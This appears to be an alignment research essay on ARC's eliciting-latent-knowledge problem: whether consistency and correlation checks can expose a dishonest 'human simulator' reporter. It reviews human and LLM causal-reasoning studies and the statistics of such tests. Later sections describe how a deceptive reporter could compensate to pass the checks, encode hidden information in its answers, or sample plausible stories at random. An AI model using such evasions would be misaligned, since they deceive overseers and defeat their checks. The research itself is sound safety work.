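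The rational change is also small if the causes are weak or if many other things could have produced the effect. It can even be in the opposite direction if the person thinks the causes are connected. Someone who believes that burglars target houses left empty after an earthquake could reasonably suspect a burglar more after hearing that there was an earthquake. An experimenter who wants to show that people explain away too little therefore has to know what those people assume about the causes, or give them enough information to determine those assumptions.

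### Experiments on people

Rottman and Hastie's 2014 review of causal reasoning found that people are often accurate but tend to explain away too little and to use information that should be irrelevant. Psychologists call the second error a Markov violation because it breaks the Markov condition, the rule that determines which variables in a Bayes net are independent.

Most of the earlier experiments described the causes only in words, which doesn't tell participants how strong they are. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, instead showed 51 students 32 cases, one at a time, and paid them for correct answers. In these cases, two quantities in the body could each raise a third. Each cause was present half the time and had a 50% chance of producing the effect, which never occurred without a cause. The students then estimated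 how likely one cause was when the effect was present:

| What the student knew about the other cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 60% | 70% |
| Nothing | 71% | 59% |
| Absent | 100% | 69% |

The students' estimates should have been 40 percentage points lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent, but they showed no reliable difference (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points higher to 6 points lower).

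The three averages can't all belong to one coherent set of beliefs. If the student knows nothing about the other cause, the probability has to lie between the values for "present" and "absent", and 59% is below both. If a reporter copied such answers question by question, no single joint distribution would fit them, so the correlation computed from them would depend on which questions the owner asked.

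When these students knew nothing about the effect, they treated the two causes as independent, with average answers of 52% and 51%. In a second experiment, which used quantities measured from 0 to 100, 50 students did not treat the causes as independent. Before they knew the effect, they raised their estimate of one cause by 0.23 to 0.48 points (95% confidence interval) for each extra point of the other, when they should not have changed it. Once they knew the effect, they should have lowered their estimate by 0.8 points for each extra point, but they lowered it by only 0.14 to 0.42.

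An experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017) has become the standard comparison for language models. They told 48 New York University students about two causes of one effect, such as high urbanization and low interest in religion, each said to raise social mobility. Dettki, Lake and colleagues report in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) that the students explained away weakly, and that they judged each cause more likely when the other was present if they had no information about the effect.

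Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, put the students' explaining away at about 0.1. When the effect was present, the students judged one cause about 10 points less likely if the other cause was present than if it was absent. A Bayes net with the average settings fitted to the students' answers in the 2025 paper gives a difference of about 18 points. This comparison is rough, because the students' weak explaining away also influenced the fit.

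These experiments elicit one probability at a time, but ARC's test depends on the joint frequency with which a reporter says both "tampering" and "safe" about the same future. Davis and Rehder came closer to measuring this in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*. They taught 60 students about two causes of one effect, then had each student distribute 50 pennies among the eight combinations of the three variables in the proportions they expected to see.

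The two causes were positively correlated in the students' arrangements, although they should have been independent. Among the pennies where the effect was present, the causes were negatively correlated, but much more weakly than in the best-fitting Bayes net. The positive correlation was a moderate effect, averaging about 0.47 standard deviations from zero, and the negative one was a small effect, averaging about 0.27.

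People are better at judging whether a probability should rise or fall when the change is larger. Cruz and colleagues gave 37 people exact probabilities for the mosquito-borne fever scenario and asked only whether a bite from one type of mosquito became more or less likely. When learning of a bite from another type should have lowered the probability by about 4 points, 35% of answers were "lower", close to the one-third expected from guessing. When learning that another type had not bitten should have raised it by about 16 points, 66% of answers were correctly "higher".

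### Why people fall short

Davis and Rehder explain both habits with a model they call the mutation sampler, in which people imagine concrete cases and count them instead of calculating probabilities. For two causes and an effect, people start with a case where all three are present or all three are absent, because such cases obviously fit the idea that causes produce effects. They then consider changing one of the three. If the new case is more likely, they move to it. If it is less likely, they move to it with a probability equal to the new case's probability divided by the old one's.

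With enough samples, this procedure gives the correct probabilities. But Davis and Rehder think people take only about a dozen, so the starting cases have too much influence. The two causes match in both starting cases, which makes them seem positively correlated. One starting case also combines the effect with both causes, which weakens explaining away.

The mutation sampler fitted people's probability judgments better than an ordinary Bayes net in all 19 experimental conditions that Davis and Rehder examined, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) then experimentally confirmed a new prediction of the sampler, that Markov violations in a network of four causal links should disappear if one link is described as preventing its effect. The sampler predicts this because no starting case then fits all four links.

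*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that people in a hurry did not commit more Markov violations or fail to explain away more often. If people reason by drawing samples, they should have made more of both mistakes, because they would have taken fewer samples.

There are several other accounts. People may give more weight than the experimenter intended to causes that nobody mentioned. Some may associate the variables, so that the presence of any one makes the others seem more likely. Mental model theory holds that people list the possibilities and treat them as equally likely. Rehder (2024), in *Supplemental Materials for Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, works out its predictions. If either cause always produces the effect, and the effect can also occur without them, there are five possibilities. Each cause is present in half of the possibilities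 that include the other cause and in a third of those that don't, so the causes are positively correlated, with a phi coefficient of about +0.17. In the four possibilities where the effect occurs, the causes are independent, so the theory predicts no explaining away.

These accounts predict different joint answers from a reporter that copies people:

| How the person reasons | Correlation between the causes overall | Correlation when the effect is present |
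|---|---|---|
| Ideal inference | None | Negative |
| Ideal inference, with room for other causes | None | Negative but weaker |
| Mutation sampler | Positive | Weakly negative |
| Mental models | Positive | None |
| Association | Positive | Positive |

The pennies match the mutation sampler's row, but the same averages could come from a group in which some people reason ideally and others reason by association.

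### ARC's example with a more realistic person

We can apply the mutation sampler to ARC's example to see how much this matters. The owner still gives tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each. To explain why the diamond looks safe, the owner first imagines a night when both happened. Each step then has a two-thirds chance of removing one of the causes, because a night with only one is 99 times as likely as a night with both.

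After that, the imagined night almost never changes. Removing the second cause would leave the diamond's appearance unexplained, and bringing back the first would make the night much less likely. (An owner who starts from a night with no diamond and neither cause stays there, because every single change gives an impossible night. Those samples don't affect what the owner infers from a safe-looking diamond.)

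On average, about 1.5 of the owner's samples contain both causes, so an owner who takes ten samples will think both causes are present on 15% of the nights when the diamond looks safe, compared with 0.5% for an ideal reasoner. The next table shows the phi coefficient between tampering and safety in the answers of a human simulator that copies this owner.

| Samples per judgment | Both causes, when the diamond looks safe | Phi with *X* (looks safe 49.5% of the time) | Phi when predictor and owner agree (2%) |
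|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| 8 | 19% | +0.04 | +0.31 |
| 10 | 15% | −0.03 | +0.26 |
| 32 | 5% | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | −0.32 | 0 |

With ten samples, close to the average Davis and Rehder fitted to the penny arrangements, the correlation ARC expected with *X* almost disappears. The simulator reports both events in 760 of 10,000 futures, compared with about 815 if its answers were independent and had the same rates. An owner who looked only at these inputs would probably conclude that the reporter was honest.

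In the last column, where the predictor and the owner agree about the footage, this simulator's answers are positively correlated (phi = +0.26), while the direct translator's are still independent. A test that looked for correlations of either sign, including on inputs without a probability gap, could catch a reporter that copies human mistakes. But owners who share the habit may not find a positive correlation strange, so they would need to know from the vault's design that the causes are independent.

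Suppose the owner explains away by only 10 points, like the students in Rehder and Waldmann's experiment. Among futures where the diamond looks safe, the simulator then makes tampering 10 points less common when the diamond is safe than when it isn't. If it still reports each event as often as in ARC's example, phi with *X* is +0.27. It also reports neither cause in about 1,100 of the 4,951 futures where the diamond looks safe, so the owner would have to believe in some third explanation.

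Real owners may reason better than this about a vault. The mutation sampler's settings come from a task in which people thought each cause was present about half the time and only moderately likely to produce the effect. In the vault, the causes are rare and always make the diamond look safe. Rottman and Hastie think people may explain away properly in such cases, as a doctor might treat two rare diseases as practically exclusive. In a version of their first experiment with more extreme probabilities, people explained away more, though still not enough. An owner's answers could therefore produce a correlation ranging from close to ARC's −0.32 to above zero.

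### Language models on the same tasks

If a developer builds a reporter from a language model, the model's way of reasoning about causes may affect what the reporter learns to imitate. Dettki and colleagues gave four models the questions that Rehder and Waldmann had given students. GPT-4o explained away the most, followed by Claude 3 Opus, and both did so more than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't explain away. When the effect had occurred, they judged one cause more likely if the other was present.

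GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro also treated the causes as positively related before seeing the effect, more strongly than the students did. Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating them as independent, and GPT-4o treated them as slightly negatively related. So GPT-4o and Claude were closer to ideal reasoning than the students were, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro were further from it. But GPT-4o and Claude also agreed best with the students across all 11 questions, with rank correlations of about 0.63, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini Pro.

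*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) extended the comparison to many more models. OpenAI's o3 treated the causes as perfectly independent. Eight models showed Markov violations when they answered directly. Reasoning step by step before answering helped most of these eight but made some worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues tested more than 20 models, and also replaced the meaningful names with random strings and added irrelevant sentences to some of the questions. Most models explained away much more than the students and showed almost no Markov violations. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same way under every condition. Smaller and older models were more easily disrupted, so models released since the study probably differ from people at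 least as much.

The fitted Bayes nets suggest why. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost as if the stated causes always produced the effect and nothing else could. ARC's vault example makes the same assumption, which makes explaining away as strong as possible. The students gave more weight to possible other causes, which isn't clearly a mistake. The questions gave no probabilities and didn't specify whether other causes existed, so stronger explaining away doesn't always mean better reasoning.

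In these experiments, the models gave their own judgments rather than predicting what a person would say, so the results don't show what a human simulator built from such a model would do. The simulator might apply the model's more exact reasoning to a person's assumptions, which would produce the negative correlation that ARC described. Or it might learn people's reasoning habits along with their assumptions, which would produce a weak or positive correlation.

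You couldn't tell from rank correlation with people's answers which of these the model had learned. In the 2026 study, some models using step-by-step reasoning reached rank correlations with the students of up to about 0.85, even though most models explained away far more than the students did.

The vault's training labels might not show whether the labeller's reasoning is ideal or habitual either. A labeller who can see both the tampering and the stolen diamond has nothing left to explain away, so both kinds of reasoning would give the same labels. The labels would differ mainly when the labeller has to guess at hidden causes, and ARC plans to try to keep those episodes out of the training data.

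## How could the pattern be tested for, and how many answers would it take?

In ARC's example, about 80 forecasts with property *X* would usually be enough to expose a human simulator that reasons perfectly from the owner's assumptions. If the predictor gave reassuring footage a 5% chance instead of 50%, the same test would need roughly 33,000 forecasts. The owner also has to find a suitable *X*, and a long search will turn up suspicious correlations by chance.

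### ARC's procedure

Christiano and colleagues wrote the test as a short program. Their predictor first takes the opening footage and the planned actions and produces a range of possible internal states, each a list of numbers that describes one course of events. A separate part turns a state into the later footage. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting situation and a plan, with no outcome attached.
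2. Have the predictor draw one internal state.
3. Ask the reporter which description on a list best fits that state. For the vault, the list has 16 descriptions, one for each combination of four yes-or-no facts: whether the plan has *X*, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe.
4. Repeat many times and convert the tallies to proportions.
5. Show the proportions to a person, who scores how implausible they are.

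The test uses states drawn before any outcome exists, whereas ordinary training of the reporter uses states inferred from footage of what happened. The vault therefore never has to carry out the plans being tested, so the owner can test dangerous ones safely.

The owner can check two of the four facts without trusting the reporter, because *X* is a property of the plan and the predictor can display the footage. The owner has to trust the reporter only about tampering and safety.

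The wording in step 3 is a weakness because a human simulator that always gives the most likely description may show no correlation. Asking the reporter to draw one description at random, in proportion to its probability, would avoid this.

### Reading the sixteen proportions

Suppose the owner runs the test on a million inputs, of which 1% have *X*, 1% involve tampering and 1% involve a successful defence.

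| Inputs | Diamond looks safe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with *X* | 4,951 | 49.5% |
| 990,000 without *X* | 14,949 | 1.5% |
| All 1,000,000 | 19,900 | 1.99% |

The first row gives the predictor's probability of reassuring footage when *X* is present. The owner compares it with their own estimate of 1.99%. An owner who can't name a number but thinks *X* is irrelevant can use the second row as a baseline. Either way, the footage is far more common with *X* than the owner expects. If either cause alone makes the diamond look safe, the suspicious correlation is negative.

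The tallies can't show that tampering and a successful defence are independent when *X* is present, so the owner must also have some other reason to believe it.

Christiano and colleagues don't define the scoring in step 5. They note that a consistency rule has to allow for human errors without becoming trivial, and they postpone the details because they don't consider them the main obstacle. But one natural way to score the proportions would favor the wrong reporter.

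Suppose the person scores the answers by how far the reported proportions are from the expected ones. A standard measure is relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the reported and expected probabilities. It is 1.57 for the direct translator's answers about the two causes and 1.26 for the human simulator's, so the human simulator looks more plausible. This would happen with other numbers too, because the human simulator's average answers follow Jeffrey's rule. That rule gives the distribution with the lowest relative entropy from the person's prior among all those that match how often the footage looks safe.

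The person should therefore ignore how surprising the two rates are and look only at whether the causes occur together as often as independence requires. For a human simulator that draws complete stories, the answer is simple:

reported "both" / "both" expected from independence = *q* / *p*

Here *q* is the person's probability of reassuring footage and *p* is the predictor's. With *X*, the ratio is 1.99 / 49.51, or 4%. This matches the 25 coincidences reported in 10,000 futures, compared with about 619 expected under independence.

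### How many futures with *X*

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the causes are independent. Its power is the chance that it detects a real correlation, and researchers often aim for 80%. For two yes-or-no variables, the usual test statistic, Pearson's chi-square, equals the number of cases times phi squared, as *Case-control studies for rare diseases* (2012) explains. The number of futures needed is then approximately

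*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / phi² = 7.85 / phi²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, lists 785 cases for a correlation of 0.1 and 87 for 0.3, in line with this formula. The next table applies it to the vault, with the owner still giving each cause a 1% chance.

| Predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe | Phi | Futures with *X* needed | "Both" if independent | "Both" from the human simulator |
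|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | −0.318 | 78 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 25% | −0.132 | 449 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | −0.042 | 4,370 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 5% | −0.016 | 32,600 | 21 | 8.2 |

These figures are for a test that looks for a correlation of either sign. An owner who has already worked out which sign to expect can test for only that sign, which reduces the first figure to 62 and the last to about 25,700.

The figures also assume that the human simulator reasons ideally. If it copied an owner who judges each case from ten imagined examples, as people seem to do in some experiments, phi would be only about −0.03 even in ARC's example, and the test would need roughly 10,000 futures.

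### When the events are rare

The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when some combination of answers is expected only a few times. In *Alternative Tests for Contingency Tables*, Howell considers the approximation good when every combination has an expected count of at least five. Howell also cites a 2007 study by Campbell that found a slightly adjusted version satisfactory for two-by-two tables when the smallest expected count is above one.

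The first row of the table falls just short of five, but this matters little. A typical set of 78 answers from the human simulator would have 19 with tampering only, 19 with a safe diamond only, 40 with neither and none with both. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, gives these counts a p-value of 0.4%, so independent causes would rarely produce counts this extreme.

Fisher's test treats the totals for tampering and safety as fixed in advance, but the owner fixes only the number of futures. According to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, exact tests that don't fix these totals tend to be less conservative and more powerful.

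*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian method for small samples. The method starts by treating every set of probabilities for the four combinations as equally likely, then updates on the counts. With this method, the probability that the true correlation is zero or positive is about 0.1% for the same 78 answers.

In the last row of the table, the formula overestimates how many futures are needed. The test has to distinguish about 8 coincidences from about 21, and a count that averages 8 varies less than the formula assumes. Calculating the probability of each count directly gives about 25,000 futures instead of 32,600.

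The serious problem is having too few futures for any result to count as evidence. With 1,000 futures in the 5% case, the expected number of coincidences under independence is 0.6, so finding none would be unsurprising. The owner would need about 5,800 futures before even finding none was significant at the 5% level.

*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) shows that the power of an independence test depends on the number of rare events, not the total sample size. In one simulation, the number of events stayed at 100 while the total sample grew from 200 to 2,000. The correlation shrank and the power levelled off well below 100%. A large effect can therefore produce a small phi. In the 5% case, phi is only −0.016, although the human simulator reports both causes together 60% less often than expected under independence. The ratio of reported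 to expected co-occurrences is easier to interpret.

A human simulator would be much easier to catch if it gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations. Much of the noise in the test comes from drawing one story at random for each future, since a person who sees a safe-looking diamond gives "both" only a 0.5% chance. If the reporter outputs that 0.5% directly, the owner only has to estimate how often the footage looks safe, and a few hundred futures would be enough in the 5% case. This wouldn't work if the reporter copied people's inconsistent probabilities.

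### Finding a useful property

A useful *X* changes the predictor's expected observations but looks irrelevant to the owner. If the owner already understood the effect of *X*, there would be no probability gap.

Before asking the reporter anything, the owner can compare how often the predictor's footage looks safe for plans with and without each property, and keep as candidates the properties that make a large, unexplained difference. The correlation test should then use new forecasts, because choosing properties by their footage slightly favors samples in which tampering and safety are negatively correlated by chance. The bias arises because, for given rates of tampering and safety, the diamond looks safe most often when the two rarely coincide.

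*X* also has to occur often enough to test, but a common property can't have a large effect on a rare event. If tampering happens on 1% of inputs, a property found on 2% of inputs can raise the chance of tampering to at most 50%, and one found on 20% can raise it to at most 5%. In the best case, the owner would need about 3,700 randomly chosen inputs to test the first property and about 93,000 to test the second. A rare property with a strong effect is therefore the better target.

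Once the owner has chosen a property *X*, they can collect plans that have it and forecast only those, rather than wait for it to turn up in random inputs. Selecting plans this way doesn't bias the test.

It is tempting to take one plan with *X* and draw 80 futures from it. That is a valid test of that plan, but it reveals little about other plans with *X*. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect in tests of language models on math questions. Scores based on 100 questions from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

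1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for *ρ*, the 100 related questions were worth about 13 unrelated ones. Futures from near-copies of one plan could lose much of their value in the same way.

### Searching through many properties

Each test involves *X* and two facts that should be independent. Suppose the owner has 50 candidates for *X* and 20 yes-or-no facts to ask about. The facts form 190 pairs, which makes 9,500 possible tests. Even if the reporter is honest and every pair is independent, running all the tests at the 5% level will produce about 475 false alarms. A UCLA OARC teaching page on statistical power calls this alpha inflation.

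The most extreme false alarms can be stronger than the correlation a human simulator produces. With 78 futures per test and reasonably common facts, the strongest correlation among 9,500 honest results would typically be about 0.4 in size, compared with 0.32 for the human simulator in ARC's example. An owner who reported only the most suspicious pattern could make almost any reporter look dishonest.

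Cohen recommends a 1% level when a study tests several hypotheses, but that would still leave about 95 false alarms here. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the owner could set the level for each test at 5% divided by 9,500. This raises the number of futures needed for ARC's example only from 78 to about 290.

Searching one set of inputs and confirming the results on another requires fewer answers. The owner might choose the ten most suspicious tests from the first set, write down the expected sign of each correlation, and repeat only those tests on the second set. Using a 0.5% significance level for each test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Detecting a correlation as strong as ARC's then takes about 130 new futures per test.

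The second set has to be separate from the first. Qiu first divided the math templates within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both sets. But easy and hard templates often came from the same original question, and 28 to 37 of the questions in the first set also appeared in the second. Qiu then divided the data by original question, but the main results barely changed. The equivalent in the vault is to keep all variants of a plan in the same set.

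Testing on held-out inputs filters out coincidental correlations, but a real connection between the causes will appear in both the original and held-out inputs. The owner should therefore decide which pairs of facts are independent before seeing any correlations. Someone who already knows that two answers are correlated can usually think of a reason why they should be, but may not look for one if they already suspect the reporter.

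## Would training against the pattern produce an honest reporter?

Someone who finds a suspicious correlation in a trained reporter's answers can discard the reporter. Christiano and colleagues proposed also penalising the correlation during training. This might make an honest reporter the easiest kind to learn, but it might also produce a human simulator whose answers no longer show the correlation.

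### Examining a reporter and training one

Passing a test is evidence of honesty only if dishonest reporters are more likely to fail it than honest ones. Suppose half of all reporters are honest, and that honest ones pass the correlation test 95% of the time and human simulators 20% of the time. A reporter that passes is then 83% likely to be honest. If the developer trains the reporters against the test until the simulators also pass 95% of the time, a reporter that passes is only 50% likely to be honest. The test results would look the same if training had turned the simulators into honest reporters.

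The owner could keep some properties and some pairs of facts out of training and test the reporter on them later. That would expose a reporter that had learned to pass particular tests, but not one that had learned a general way to hide the correlation.

Christiano describes a broader version of this problem in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Developers who penalize bad behavior may get models that still seek reward and only try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks evidence from the last few years makes this look more likely.

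In ARC's proposal, the reporter's training loss is its loss on labelled questions plus a penalty multiplied by a weight, which the sample code sets to 0.1. ARC leaves the size of the penalty to a person's judgement. To see how the two parts interact, suppose instead that the penalty is phi squared and that each wrong answer to a labelled question adds 1 to the loss.

In ARC's example, the human simulator's phi of −0.32 then gives it a penalty of about 0.01, and the direct translator gets no penalty. If both answer every labelled question correctly, training favors the direct translator. But if the labellers make predictable mistakes on more than about 1% of questions, training favors the human simulator, because only the simulator copies the mistakes. If only one test in a hundred uses a property that reveals the correlation, the average penalty drops to 0.0001, and one predictable mistake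 in 10,000 labels is enough to favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think very careful labelling could perhaps reduce errors to one in a billion, so the problem may be manageable.

A larger weight would also help, but it would make wrong penalties more harmful. If the robber tampers first and steals only when the theft will go unnoticed, the honest answers about tampering and safety have a phi of −1, and the human simulator's have a phi of −0.5. The penalty is 0.1 for the honest reporter and 0.025 for the simulator, so training would favor the simulator. An owner who sees the same correlation in a finished reporter can at least investigate before deciding what to do.

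The form of the penalty matters too. A penalty that applies only to negative correlations, and shrinks as the correlation becomes more positive, lets a dishonest reporter score better than an honest one by overcorrecting. Squaring phi prevents this when the causes are independent. In general, the honest reporter should get the lowest penalty. Christiano and colleagues think this is hard to arrange because the human's model contains systematic errors, and they say they have very little idea whether that difficulty rules out the approach.

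### Why consistency might make honesty cheaper

ARC argues that the penalty would make human simulation take more computation. An ordinary human simulator handles each input separately and only has to find the answer a person would give to that one. Once training also compares answers across inputs, the simulator has to make its answers consistent with each other. If the checks use randomly chosen sets of inputs, the simulator has no information about which other inputs its answer must agree with, and the number of possible sets is enormous. The direct translator doesn't need this extra computation, because its answers all describe the same predictor's model.

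Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A checker with little computing power can verify far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. A single prover can choose the most convincing reply to each question, but two provers have to keep their answers consistent without knowing what the other was asked. For many problems, the only practical way to pass is to tell the truth. This is only an analogy, since the theorem relies on carefully designed questions, and people's checks on a reporter might be much easier to satisfy.

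The extra work affects the outcome only if training limits or penalizes computation, so Christiano and colleagues see consistency checks as an addition to a speed penalty. A speed penalty alone favors the direct translator if looking up the predictor's conclusions takes less computation than repeating a person's inference. The checks are meant to increase the computation that a reporter needs if it repeats the person's inference.

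### What it would cost to compensate

Training against the pattern might produce a reporter that still reasons as a person would and then adjusts its answers to pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to do this. Otherwise, the checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose among several consistent stories.

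How the work grows with the size of the predictor matters more. The direct translator may have to combine more and more of the predictor's variables as the predictor gets larger, and ARC sees no obvious limit to this. The work of imitating a person depends on the size of the person's model, which stays the same. If the work of compensating also stays roughly the same, dishonesty will take less work than honesty once the predictor is large enough. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming that translation takes one unit of work for every billion nodes in the predictor.

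| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator that fails the checks | Human simulator that passes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 trillion | 10,000 | 50 | 500 |

With a predictor of 10 billion nodes, training favors the honest reporter even without the checks. With 100 billion, it favors the honest reporter only because the checks rule out the ordinary human simulator. With 10 trillion, it favors the simulator that compensates. In this example, the checks mean that training favors the honest reporter with predictors ten times larger than it otherwise would, but not with arbitrarily large ones.

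Compensating seems to depend partly on the predictor, because the reporter needs to know where the person's expectations about the footage are wrong. Christiano and colleagues think a much smaller approximate model might be accurate enough for this, so the reporter wouldn't have to run the full predictor repeatedly.

They also call their argument that cheating would be easy "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honesty a large advantage. That would require compensating to get harder at least as fast as translating does as the predictor grows, which would happen if no small model could identify which of the person's expectations were wrong.

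Translation might also take less computation than assumed in the table. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so the direct translator may be able to reuse its work, and a larger predictor might leave more work to reuse. But this would help only if the training questions included cases where reusing that work saves computation. Christiano and colleagues mention encryption as an example of a problem that is extremely hard to solve by inference. An encrypted message would favor the direct translator only if the predictor could decode it.

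A penalty could be useful even if it still favored a dishonest reporter. The reporter might compute the honest answer as a step towards a convincing one, and developers could then try to extract that step. ARC suggests doing this with imitative generalization, which searches for information a person could use to do a model's job, instead of training the model to do the job directly. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50% chance of making the penalties strong enough for this.

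If they had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. One of these could be a reporter trained against the correlation. If it had only learned to hide the correlation, another reporter might still report the tampering. This stops working if training rewards the reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with one another.

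### A reporter that picks a plausible world at random

ARC's 2022 contest showed that penalizing one sign of dishonesty can favor a human simulator that lacks that sign. A human simulator can't distinguish between two worlds with identical footage, so some of the 197 entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were hard to predict or changed when the predictor's internal state changed.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could get this reward by choosing at random. It would work out which worlds a person would find plausible after seeing the footage, then use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one. Its answers would change with the predictor's state but would have nothing to do with what the state represented. In ARC's example, this reporter would report tampering in only roughly 2,460 of the 4,900 futures where it happened.

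The correlation test can catch this reporter, because it is the same human simulator that draws one complete story for each future. The two tests catch different simulators:

| Reporter | Do answers vary when the footage is the same? | Phi in ARC's example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | 0 |
| Human simulator that names the likeliest story | No | Often none |
| Human simulator that picks a plausible story at random | Yes | −0.32 |

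Penalizing only the correlation would favor the simulator in the second row, and rewarding only variety would favor the one in the third. Doing both would rule out these two simulators, but not one that chose at random and then compensated for the correlation.

The test also misses the random reporter when the probability gap is small. For the owner who already expects the vault to work 90% of the time, phi is only −0.007, and detecting a correlation that weak would take about 150,000 futures.

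Other contestants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful as well as varied. They proposed training a second AI to use the answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. Random answers would be hard for the second AI to use. But the two AIs could learn a code that hides information in the reporter's phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't judge.

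Consistency checks make such codes harder to use because the reporter can't invent each answer separately. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a remaining counterexample, in which the reporter encodes the information in its choice of a whole plausible world. Some details, such as events on the dark side of the moon, have almost no bearing on the other answers, so the checks barely restrict them. The footage can also leave open whether tampering occurred. If the code used this detail but kept the person's proportions of plausible stories, the correlation in ARC's example would still be −0.32. If it used only unrelated details, there would be no correlation to find. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that failed only in this way, because it isn't clear that a reporter could encode information like this efficiently.

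### Whether the impossibility theorem rules it out

Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect. Whether their result covers training against a correlation depends on how the proof represents feedback.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for a model's decisions and for the score it receives. One example is a model that reads a weather report with temperature, rainfall and wind measurements, then answers questions about the weather. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, and the score can depend on sunshine only through things the developers do observe. In the main theorem, an evaluator makes a best guess about the truth, and the model scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

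The proof compares two goals a model might learn, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same behavior is best for both goals, so a method that might return any model with perfect training scores might return one that aims to give the evaluator's answer.

Friedl and colleagues call such a method indifferent between two models, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could return either one. A tendency towards honesty therefore does not avoid the theorem unless the developers know about it.

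The formal setup has one decision and one score, so the score covers a single answer to a single question. The setup assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption the paper calls optimistic. The companion result, that predictable mistakes by the evaluator guarantee dishonesty, also assumes that the model's answers affect only its score.

A correlation penalty doesn't fit into that score, because the correlation exists only across many futures and doesn't make any single answer of "tampering" right or wrong. The penalty could instead be part of the training algorithm, which in the paper's definition receives the whole dataset and can compare its entries. But then the algorithm would no longer be indifferent. In ARC's example, it would penalize the human simulator and not the direct translator, so the theorem doesn't apply to the choice between them.

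The paper's abstract states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the model's behavior can produce an honest model with certainty. That would include a correlation penalty, which depends only on behavior, but the paper's theorem covers only indifferent strategies.

The penalty also avoids a problem with human labels. If people labelled individual answers about footage that fools them, their mistakes would teach the model to be dishonest. The correlation test can use the same footage because nobody has to judge whether a particular answer is correct.

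The proof's reasoning still applies to a simulator that compensates. If some dishonest reporter does as well as the honest one on every label and every check, and the developers don't know which of the two training will return, they can't be certain that the trained reporter is honest. ARC suspects that such a dishonest reporter always exists. If so, the theorem rules out relying on the penalty alone, but not using a method known to prefer reporters that need less computation, provided the honest reporter needs less than the dishonest one.

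The theorem also differs from ARC's vault example in how the simulator answers. Friedl and colleagues define the evaluation simulator as a model that gives the evaluator's best guess, not a random draw from the evaluator's beliefs. In the vault example, a simulator that always gives the most likely story often shows no correlation, so there would be nothing to penalize.

### Asking why the answers fit together

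Since a dishonest reporter might learn to give consistent answers, Christiano and colleagues also considered checking why a reporter's answers are consistent. They thought this was probably their most exciting approach, though a vague one.

A direct translator's answers fit together because the parts of the predictor's model fit together. For instance, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. If one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another represents it at eleven, a strong connection between the two explains why the translator's answers agree. A human simulator's answers fit together because it searches for stories a person would find consistent, and because the footage usually follows the patterns people expect. ARC's correlation appears when the footage stops following those patterns.

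A simulator that compensated would report tampering and a successful defence as independent, just as the direct translator would. The simulator would do so because it had adjusted its answers, and the direct translator because the predictor doesn't connect the two events.

Christiano and colleagues call this another case of explaining away. Consistent answers are evidence that the reporter has correctly matched the predictor's model to the human's. If we find that the reporter has a procedure for making its answers consistent, that procedure explains the consistency, and we have less reason to believe the match is correct. They expect a dishonest reporter to have difficulty avoiding this, since the reason for its consistency would often involve which answers training rewards rather than facts about the vault.

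Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same idea to the predictor. Developers start with episodes in which nobody tampered with the cameras and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond. When a new forecast shows a diamond, they check whether that explanation still holds. Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but that explanation no longer holds.

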